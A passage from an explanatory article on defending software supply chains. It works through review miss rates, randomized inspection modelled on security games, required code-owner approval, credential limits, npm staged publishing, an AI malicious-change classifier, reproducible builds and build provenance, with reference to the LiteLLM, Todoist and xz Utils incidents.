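If review misses 80% of attacks in category B and a later monitoring system independently misses 30%, only 24% would escape both. But a later check may catch an attack without preventing the damage. Monitoring exposed the intrusion at Todoist after the attacker had downloaded the data, and Upwind's researcher reported the LiteLLM release after it had become available to install.

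### Random inspection and security games

A team can also make its coverage harder to predict. Researchers study this problem with security games, mathematical models in which a defender has too few guards to cover every target. In the standard version, the defender first commits to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker can learn those probabilities by watching, but not where the guards will be on a particular day. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on such a model to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols.

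For code review, suppose that a specialist has time to inspect half of the changes in category B and detects 90% of the problems in those. The other half get the usual review, which detects 20%. If the specialist follows a rule that an attacker can work out, the attacker can stay in the other half and still face a miss rate of 80%. If the specialist chooses at random, the attacker's expected miss rate falls to:

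0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 80% = 45%

The team would miss 45% of accidental bugs under either method, provided the rule is unrelated to where bugs occur. Randomness therefore doesn't make the team worse at catching accidental bugs, and it helps only against someone who is trying to avoid inspection.

The models also include how much each target is worth to the attacker. Suppose a successful attack through category B is worth four times as much as one through category A, where reviewers miss 20% of attacks. Reviewers would have to cut B's miss rate to 5% to make it no more attractive than A. This supports giving sensitive files more scrutiny than their share of ordinary bugs would justify.

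Random inspection will deter an attacker using a stolen account less than it deters someone carrying a weapon through an airport. The person at the airport risks arrest, but the attacker may lose only the account and can try again with another. Inspection also has to happen before the change takes effect. Inspecting merged workflow files on Friday is too late if the workflow ran on Monday and exposed the credentials.

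If B is only a tenth of all changes, the team may be able to find enough specialist time to inspect every change in B instead of choosing at random. That would reduce the miss rate in B to 10%, leaving A as the weakest category at 20%.

### How defenders protect sensitive files

The most direct way to raise the lowest detection rate is to require approval from someone who understands the file. GitHub lets a project list the owners of files or folders and block a merge until one of them approves. A team could assign its workflow and build files to people who know them, and should do the same for the list of owners. This addresses the lack of expertise that developers described to Nejati and colleagues. But it doesn't guarantee that the owner reads carefully, and a small group of owners may delay merges. The LiteLLM team relaxed its release rule because it wanted to publish more often.

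Restricting who can override the rules is just as important. The required approval at LiteLLM worked until the attacker used a credential that could turn it off. An experimental tool that only needs to open pull requests should therefore not store an owner's token. Automated workflows should also have access only to the credentials they need, so that an altered workflow can expose only those. Todoist has since tightened the permissions of its automated processes, according to Lazzaroni, and 1Password has tightened its controls on GitHub and its build systems.

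Platforms can make some of these protections the default, so that they don't depend on each team remembering them. The security newsletter tl;dr sec summarises changes by GitHub, including safer settings for workflows that handle outside contributions. GitHub has also introduced staged publishing on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. A person has to approve a release with a second factor, such as a code or a physical key, so the automated system's credentials aren't enough to publish it. The approval happens at the registry, so a thief who controlled a project's repositories couldn't turn it off from there. This measure would not have applied to LiteLLM, which publishes its package on PyPI.

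Some companies use an AI reviewer specifically to look for malicious changes. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, receives dozens of outside pull requests a week for its open-source projects. Its system, BewAIre, classifies each change as benign or malicious in two stages and explains the classification. It checks both pull requests and code that developers push directly, including internal changes from trusted accounts. This seems a better design than adding an instruction to a general reviewer that also looks for bugs and style problems. How much better depends on how often it detects malicious changes and how often it raises false alarms for each kind of file.

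None of these measures would reveal a release archive that differs from the repository, as in xz Utils. Reproducible builds address part of that problem. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Independent people can build the program and compare results, which exposes tampering during the build. But if they all start from the same compromised archive, they will reproduce the backdoor. To catch it, they would have to build from the repository, or check that everything in the archive is in the repository or can be generated from it.

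Another protection is build provenance, a signed record of where a package came from and how it was built. Another issue of tl;dr sec lists the provenance records kept by Homebrew, a tool for installing software, as one way for users to know that they are running the code they expect. At LiteLLM, the attacker pointed the release process at a lookalike repository. An accurate record would have identified that repository, but the release would still have come from the official process. The record would have protected users only if their installation software had checked the repository's name against the correct one and blocked the installation when they didn't match.
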